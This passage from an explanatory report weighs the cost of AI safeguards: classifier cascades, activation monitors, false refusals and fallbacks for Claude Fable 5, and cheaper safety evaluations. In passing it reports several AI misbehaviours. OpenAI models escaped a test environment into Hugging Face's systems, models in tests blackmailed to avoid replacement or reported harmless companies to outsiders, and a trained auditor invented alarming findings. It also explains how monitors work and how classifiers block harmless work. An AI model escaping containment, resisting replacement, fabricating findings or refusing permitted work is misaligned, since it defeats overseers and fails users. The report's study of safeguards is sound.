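Kramár and colleagues caution that their error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, so the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain. But a cascade that only matched Flash would still be far cheaper. Every method in the study missed some attacks, including the expensive classifiers. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini services.

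Later research has tried to choose more carefully which prompts to pass to a larger model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) argues that a probe's uncertainty is not always a good reason to call the larger model, because the call wastes compute if that model does no better and can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. The method lets a developer set a limit on the number of calls, with a statistical guarantee, and get the best protection available within it. A developer can instead fix the level of protection and minimise the calls. Either way, the developer can plan for *f* in the formula in advance.

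### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage system for biological risks. A fast classifier first checks whether a text relates to biology. If it does, a reasoning model checks whether the text falls into one of several categories of dangerous information and whether the user may see it. The system covers all traffic to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, including user messages, external tool results and final answers.

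A topic filter is easier to build than a jailbreak detector, but it sends a biology student's homework to the reasoning model along with an attacker's request. The extra compute therefore depends on how much of the traffic concerns biology. If 2 percent did, and the reasoning model used half as much compute per exchange as the main model, the filter would add 1 percent to the main model's compute. A service for pharmaceutical companies might send most of its traffic to the reasoning model, which would add close to 50 percent. Anthropic's probe screens for harmful content instead of a topic, so it can let more of the harmless biology through.

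OpenAI later adopted activation-based classifiers too. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added them to its defences against customers who try to use its models for cyberattacks.

The largest overhead that OpenAI has disclosed is for monitoring its own models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system introduced after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and refer anything suspicious to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies widely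 between tasks.

That is nearly the share of compute that Anthropic's classifiers used in February 2025, even though the new system starts with activation classifiers that need little compute. By the cascade formula, most of the 20 percent presumably comes from the investigators. Their job is broader than that of a classifier that blocks dangerous chemistry, since they may have to read a long series of actions to decide whether a model was misbehaving or just doing its task in an unusual way.

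OpenAI doesn't plan to pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company had not disclosed how much of its computing the system covers, so we can't convert the 20 percent into a share of its total costs.

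## Have safeguards become less costly to users?

A company can pay for extra computing without its customers noticing, as OpenAI intends to do with its monitoring, but a false refusal leaves the customer without an answer. False refusals can also rise or fall independently of compute. A developer can make a classifier ten times cheaper to run without changing any of its decisions, or multiply the number of harmless requests it blocks by changing one number.

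### One threshold, two kinds of error

That number is the classifier's threshold. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and its classifier scores each from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.9, the system blocks 100 harmless requests and misses 20 harmful ones. At 0.5 it blocks 1,000 harmless requests and misses 5 harmful ones, and at 0.1 it blocks 20,000 and misses 1. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 60 false refusals for each extra harmful request caught. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 4,750 for each, because the last few harmful requests look most like ordinary ones.

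Now suppose researchers build a better classifier, which misses only one attack when it blocks 1,000 harmless requests. The developer can accept those 1,000 false refusals and stop more attacks, or raise the threshold until the classifier again misses five attacks but blocks perhaps 200 harmless requests. A published refusal rate therefore depends on the developer's choice as well as the classifier's quality. That choice depends on how much damage a missed attack could do, which increases with the abilities of the model behind the classifier.

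### How far refusals fell by 2026

Anthropic's best-known figures are not directly comparable, so the large improvement they suggest is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points compared with an unguarded model, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero or well above 0.38. The figure for the later system with a probe, 0.05 percent or one request in 2,000, counts only requests the classifiers blocked.

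Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older pair of classifiers, which refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. The final system refused 0.05 percent, about a third less. The cascade of two language models that came just before it refused even less, 0.036 percent.

The differences are small partly because the researchers set the thresholds of the earlier classifiers so that each would refuse about 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then compared how well the systems resisted attack. Most of the benefit of the research therefore came from reduced compute and improved protection.

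An average over all traffic also doesn't measure how often the system refuses the users most likely to be affected. If 1 percent of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals are among those, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means the system refuses 5 percent of them. The probe may have made this worse, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

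### Fable 5 and the safety margin

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (large-scale attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

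Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus because it was no longer certain that blocking the narrow set was enough. In one of its tests, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

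Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the approach in terms of a safety margin, the requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. With a wide margin, only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifiers catch more of the harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. A wide margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

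The margin can grow when a developer responds to a bypass. In an early case, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the bypass had reached only the margin and given attackers nothing new. Access to Fable 5 had been suspended under US export controls, and before restoring it, Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

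### Who encountered the blocks

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This is hard to compare with the earlier 0.05 percent, which is a share of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.05 percent chance of being flagged, about 1 percent of sessions would contain a flag. For 5 percent of sessions to contain one, about 0.26 percent of requests would have to be flagged, which is about five times the earlier rate. This conversion is rough because real flags cluster in particular conversations and Fable's classifiers covered more subjects.

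The rate was far higher for people asking about biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June 2026, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
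| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36 percent means little, because the tester chose many questions near the forbidden subjects and asked only 15 per subject. But the classifier blocked every high-school biology question, so it was evidently responding to the subject and not to any danger in the questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though the same question got a normal answer a day later.

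The blocks also affected people who were not asking about biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity from sequencing data, and wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the classifier flagged the request immediately. Patro had already converted several of the laboratory's other programs, mostly with help from Opus models.

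### What a fallback costs

How much a user loses depends on how much worse the weaker model's answer is. Independent testers ended up measuring this because the classifiers interrupted their benchmarks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the main index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but still ranked first.

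Another tester, Vals AI, scored the model both ways. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 got 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference of nearly 38 points comes from questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Users lost almost nothing on those questions because of the fallback, whereas an outright refusal would have left them without an answer.

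Results were less favorable on Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work with checkable outcomes. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 percent on tasks Opus took over, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

Software developers who built products on Fable 5 had to set up the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a flagged request returns a refusal unless the fallback setting is on. With the setting on, a flagged conversation stays with Opus for its later turns, so one false alarm can downgrade the rest of the conversation. The fallback costs little money, because Anthropic does not charge for the input when a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, and it charges a tenth of the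 normal price for Opus to read that input.

Users also lost some privacy. Anthropic required all traffic to Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

Whether this made users worse off depends on the comparison. A biologist who asked Fable 5 a question in June got an answer from Opus 4.8, which was no worse than using Opus directly. But the biologist was much worse off than with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. The comparison with Mythos 5 measures an alignment tax, and it also matters commercially if a rival releases a similar model with narrower safeguards.

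### Hidden safeguards and false refusals

One of Fable's safeguards was initially secret, which let it avoid a wide margin. Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallbacks.

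Anthropic explained, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted (Willison, 2026), that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". Attackers can learn something about where the boundary lies from each visible refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version. Still, the hidden safeguard's low false-positive rate did not make up for its secrecy, because users could not have known when an answer was worse than it should have been, or complained about a mistake.

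### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work on the classifier's constitution, the rules used to produce its training data. Researchers rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use work can serve good or harmful ends).

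In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

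Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes the 85 percent more narrowly, as a reduction in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The distinction matters to scientists. Suppose the launch version caused 1,000 fallbacks, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on research. Removing 85 percent of the elementary ones would leave 405, a reduction of about 60 percent, and researchers would see no improvement. Both descriptions can be accurate only if elementary questions caused nearly all of the original fallbacks.

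Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests more accurately. It also describes narrowing the safety margin, which would reduce false refusals even without a better classifier. Without figures for missed attacks before and after the change, readers cannot separate the two effects.

Anthropic still made the revision quickly, less than nine weeks after launch, with the method it had used since 2025. It had chosen to launch with a crude classifier and improve it later because waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months. But the revision mostly undid restrictions that Anthropic had imposed in June because of the model's new abilities. Opus 4.8 had answered the same high-school biology questions without any blocks. If the next model is again much more capable, its developer may have to widen the safety margin again before anyone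 has the data to narrow it.

### Checking the user instead of the request

Cybersecurity followed a similar course. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic told users of its programming tool Claude Code to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Requests for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, still went to Opus.

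Better classifiers can't entirely remove the remaining burden on users, because a legitimate request and a dangerous one may be identical. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably tell these scientists from someone who has copied their wording.

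Anthropic verifies life scientists and cybersecurity specialists through two programmes, which give approved applicants access to Mythos with fewer restrictions in their own field. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the first life scientists had just enrolled. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November 9, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared, while Fable kept its strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. An approved laboratory avoids most of the false refusals in its field, but it has to apply first, and a student or independent researcher may find it harder to qualify.

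## Are safety evaluations getting cheaper?

A developer has to evaluate what its model can do and how it behaves before deciding how wide to make a safety margin, and those evaluations can be expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of over $10,000 in usage fees, or more than 4,000 GPU-hours, for running one language model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Developers often repeat such tests on many versions of a model during training.

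Researchers have since made several kinds of test much cheaper. But models have also begun to do long tasks, and testing them on these costs far more than testing them on exam questions.

### Asking fewer questions

Many questions on a benchmark reveal little about a particular model. A strong model gets nearly all the easy ones right and a weak model misses nearly all the hard ones, so a tester could have guessed the results. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, offers a way to calculate how much each question reveals. In its two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

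P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. The information a question provides about ability is

*a*² × P × (1 − P)

which is highest when the tester is least sure of the result. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and every question has *a* = 1. The model has a 98 percent chance of getting a question of difficulty −2 right, so that question provides only 0.018 units of information. A question of difficulty 2 provides 0.25. Information adds up across questions, so the tester would need about 1,400 of the easy questions to measure this model as precisely as 100 well-matched ones.

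Maia Polo and colleagues used the theory to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from about 14,000 questions to 100. They collected published results for 395 models and used three-quarters of the models to estimate each question's parameters. They then grouped questions with similar parameters and kept one from each group, weighted by the group's size. The formula predicted a new model's results on the questions it wasn't given. The estimated scores for the remaining models were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by no more than 4 for almost all of them. That is accurate enough to follow a model's progress in training, but two models whose true scores differ by a point could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

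An adaptive test chooses each question based on the previous answers, so strong models soon get harder questions than weak ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built such a test from the results of 102 models and tried it on versions of six other models saved at successive points in training. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and chooses the unused question that provides the most information.

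The table compares this with asking random questions and counting the right answers. Rank error is the distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score varies from one training version to the next. Lower is better for both.

| Questions | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
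|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

A test of 50 adaptively chosen questions had slightly lower rank error than a test of 500 random ones, and clearly less fluctuation. The adaptive test also avoided most questions with wrong answer keys, because those questions are poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 with wrong keys on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. The software can also stop as soon as its estimate is precise enough. Reaching that precision took about 20 questions early in one training run and more than 80 midway through.

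Both methods rely on results from earlier models, so they can misjudge a new model that is stronger than all of them. They also suit some safety questions badly, because a benchmark score is an average, whereas a developer testing for weapons advice wants to know whether the model will ever give it. If nearly every model handles a prompt safely, P is close to 1 and the prompt reveals almost nothing about average safety. An adaptive test would skip that prompt, even if it is the one that occasionally gets an unsafe answer.

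### Models in place of testers

Testing how a model behaves, as opposed to what it knows, has mainly required researchers' time. To learn whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, researchers had to invent a company, write its emails, build the tools the model would use, run the test and read the transcripts. Anthropic notes that such evaluations take a long time to develop and may then become obsolete because models improve or the test material ends up in their training data.

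In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which automates most of this work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences of ordinary language. An auditor model plans the test, plays the user and invents the tools and their results during the conversation. If one approach fails, it can return to an earlier point and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults, and the software picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. Anthropic says testing an idea this way takes only minutes of a researcher's attention. Petri's first trial put 14 models through 111 situations.

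Researchers can also easily vary a test that is this simple to set up. Some models in the trial tried to report a fictional company's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic changed one detail at a time and found that models did this less when their instructions gave them less independence, or when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report a company even when what it was doing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

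Petri explores many behaviours, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a chosen one occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). In Bloom's four stages, a model analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might provoke it, acts them out with the model under test, and scores each result from 1 to 10. The researchers used Bloom to create tests for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, in a few days. They ran each test three times on 16 models, with 100 conversations per run, for a total of 19,200 conversations. If each conversation took five minutes to read, one person would need 1,600 hours to read them all.

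To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means that both put the transcripts in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, and they chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which are easier to rank than similar ones.

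Another test of Bloom compared ordinary models with versions instructed to behave oddly, for example by flattering the user or defending the moral worth of objects. Bloom told the two apart for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often.

Judge models do not always agree with each other. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares three of them on harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.92, but MiniMax M2.5 correlated with either of them at only 0.60 to 0.73. A developer who saves money by using one judge could therefore get rather different results depending on which it picks.

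The choice of auditor also affects the results. When Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one of the planted behaviours, which the others exposed easily. A low score can therefore mean either that the model under test is safe or that the auditor was not very good at exposing unsafe behaviour.

### Better automated tests use more computing

Some improvements since 2025 have raised computing costs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each of 181 situations with two different auditors and had three judges score every transcript. This produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per model, compared with 181 of each for one auditor and one judge.

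Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in use, so another model now checks the auditor's messages for anything implausible and requests a rewrite before the model under test sees them. Combining this check with more realistic situations produced a median drop of 47 percent in how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. The evaluations still require human labour, because people rewrote the situations by hand and Anthropic recommends reading transcripts as well as looking at the scores.

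A third version of Petri can test a model in the same software and with the same instructions it would have in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that outsiders will trust the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

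A cheaper auditor could offset some of the cost of the extra computing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate models with hidden behaviours. At first they rewarded it for finding something worrying, and it learned to make up alarming findings. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used training cases of which half had nothing to find. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. Its tests were about as realistic as Opus's, but both models scored poorly on realism, at 14.0 and 13.1.

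### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Automated testers can produce thousands of conversations, but a popular service produces millions. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, a service that answers a million requests a day will give at least one dangerous answer on 63 percent of days. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent answers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing by direct testing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million answers without a failure.

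*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from each prompt. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it normally refuses may still draw out a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

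Let *Q* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. A branch of statistics concerned with extremes, such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that for large *n*

log(1/*Q*) = *c* / *n*ᵏ

The researchers estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the small set. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. Testing ten times as many prompts shrank the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. Under the formula, the next two tenfold increases shrink it to −2.25 and then −1.69. The tester can therefore predict, after trying only 1,000 prompts, that the worst in 100,000 would succeed about 2 percent of the time.

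To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on four Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72 percent. But if the forecast is 1 in 1,000, an error of a factor of ten means the true probability could be as low as 1 in 10,000 or as high as 1 in 100, and the higher figure might call for delaying a release. The method overestimated the risk more often than it underestimated it. Its forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst.

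Most of these experiments were cheap because they measured the probability of one exact harmful text, which software can calculate from the model without generating any answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a more realistic experiment that counted any useful answer, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts. This required generating at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Much of that was for checking the forecasts, but a developer who starts from 1,000 prompts would still need 100,000 answers. The researchers acknowledge that this could be prohibitively expensive and suggest giving up early on prompts that show no sign of being among the worst.

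The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their prompts after seeing how the model responds, and they never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test.

### The cost of testing agents

Testing an agent can cost more than testing a model on exam questions. An agent uses software tools to carry out a task, which may take hundreds of steps, and the model has to process much of its earlier work again at each step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total. Each averaged $1.84 and 115,000 tokens. Running the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours, but it did not reduce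 the model charges, which depend on the number of tokens.

By March 2026, the leaderboard had data from 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark, at a total cost of about $46,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks at roughly $800. A large company can afford that, but a developer may want to test dozens of versions with different settings and repeat each test to reduce the effect of chance. Testing ten versions five times each would cost about $40,000.

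Item response theory is harder to apply here because it needs results from many earlier test-takers. The leaderboard has only 13 to 38 agents per benchmark, while Maia Polo and colleagues could use results from 395 models. Researchers have the least data for choosing questions on the tests that would benefit most from being shortened.

Reading what an agent did can cost more than running it. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had AI models do much of the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 on them, ten times what Kapoor and colleagues paid for their 21,730 attempts. An investigation of a serious incident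 is more thorough than a routine evaluation, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a typical price. The UK AI Security Institute does not appear to have published what its evaluations cost.

### Why falling AI prices do not settle the matter

All these bills are mostly for running models, and that is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

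On average, the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach that level and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes much of the improvement in benchmark scores to models that cost more to run.

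These figures describe the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score. A developer checking whether its newest model is safe has to test that model, whatever it costs to run, and can't substitute a cheaper one that does equally well on GPQA. But it can use any model as the auditor or the judge if the model does that job well enough.

Suppose an automated evaluation costs $1,000, half for running the model under test and half for the auditor and judge. A year later, an equally good auditor and judge cost one-thirteenth as much, about $38. If the developer's new model costs as much to run as the old one, the total is $538, a saving of only 46 percent. If the new model can also handle tasks twice as long, and the developer wants to test it on those, both costs double, to a total of about $1,077. That is more than the original evaluation cost, even though the price of a given level of ability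 fell 13-fold. The saving on the auditor could also be smaller, since an auditor that was good enough last year may elicit little from a more capable model.

If a developer keeps using last year's tasks, they gradually stop distinguishing the best models from one another. Once every leading model scores 95 percent or more, a one-point difference may reflect only chance or errors in the answer key. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evaluations of known risks alongside monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. Of these, only the static evaluations can stay the same from one model to the next, so only they get the full benefit of falling prices. They remain useful for checking that a smaller company's model, or an update to an old one, meets a standard that the leading models met years ago.

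## Do the cheap versions still protect?

Researchers usually defend a cheaper safety method by showing that it scores about as well as the expensive one on the same test. But a cheaper method can match that score and still fail to serve its purpose if the test is too similar to the method's training, or if an average score obscures the failures that matter. This has happened with image classifiers, DPO, probes, simple text filters and shortened benchmarks.

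### Image classifiers that passed their own test

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, such as cats and lorries, and changes too small for a person to notice can make it choose the wrong category. Adversarial training defends against this by looking for the most damaging small change to each training image, then training the classifier to label the changed image correctly. By 2019 it had withstood serious testing, while many rival defences had failed.

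Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training instead minimises

average of [ max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*, θ) ]

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *L* the penalty for a wrong answer and δ the change to the image. A typical limit on δ lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

Most of the computation goes into finding the maximum. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so the software searches for it in *K* steps. Each step needs a full pass forward and back through the network, which is about as much work as an ordinary training update. One update therefore takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or eight times as much for the usual seven steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a slightly smaller increase on CIFAR-10,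 a standard collection of small photographs, where ordinary training took 780 minutes and the seven-step method took 5,418.

Using each backward pass for two purposes removed nearly all of the difference. The pass that updates the network can also show how to make the change to the image more damaging. The software trains on each batch of images several times in a row so that the change can become more damaging, and it goes through the whole dataset fewer times to keep the total work constant.

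With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The classifier correctly labelled 46.8 percent of maliciously altered images, compared with 45.8 percent for the seven-step method and none for ordinary training. On unaltered images it scored 86.0 percent, about one point below the seven-step method and nine below ordinary training, so adversarial training still reduced capability. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Shafahi and colleagues used four GPUs for two days, while earlier teams had needed 53 or 128 GPUs.

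In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) cut the search further, to one step, which other researchers had dismissed as too weak. They started the search from a random point near the image instead of the image itself. Their classifier reached 45 percent accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images after six minutes of training. Earlier papers had reported 10 hours for the "free" method and 80 hours for the seven-step one.

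Most of that gain came from general ways to speed up training, such as a better schedule for the size of updates and lower-precision arithmetic. When Wong and colleagues applied the same techniques to the seven-step method, it took only 17.5 minutes, so the one-step search itself saved a little under two-thirds of the time.

Some versions of the one-step method failed completely, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run without the random start. Around the 23rd pass through the training images, accuracy against the one-step search jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent, while accuracy against a multi-step search fell from 40.1 percent to zero. A developer who measured only the one-step score would have thought the classifier had become twice as robust.

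The one-step search assumes that the classifier's error rises in a nearly straight line as the image changes. This holds early in training. At the collapse, the error becomes sharply curved around each image, so the single step finds a harmless change and misses damaging ones nearby. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature by comparing the direction of steepest increase in error at an image with the direction at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are unrelated. During the collapse, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05. In a tiny network with four filters, one filter that amplified noise caused most of the curvature, and switching it off raised the value from 0.08 to 0.71.

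The random start delayed the collapse more than it prevented it. The 2022 paper *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* found that it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest change the method could handle from 6 to 9 steps of colour, and that accuracy was zero at 10. The "free" method also collapsed, at larger changes. On ImageNet, however, the one-step method did not collapse with the small changes that earlier papers had used.

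As an early repair, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step search on one batch of images after each pass and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. One run that would otherwise have ended with zero accuracy on altered images finished with 38.9 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 71 percent instead of 85. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a few batches of multi-step training after each collapse restored the classifier's robustness, even without a random start.

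Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps the two directions aligned. It prevented the collapse but made training three times slower. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding stronger random noise to the training images, and matched or beat the penalty's robustness with a third of the computation. This made the fast method work, two years after it was first published. Researchers still disagree about why the original version fails. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that earlier repairs do not adequately explain the mechanism, so even a repaired version still needs the multi-step test.

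### Refusal training that reduced refusals

DPO's loss rewards only a wider gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, so training can make both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and investigate which answers become more likely instead.

The first experiments used one prompt and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. Earlier work had attributed such drops in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity or interference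 between training examples, but here they occurred with a single example.

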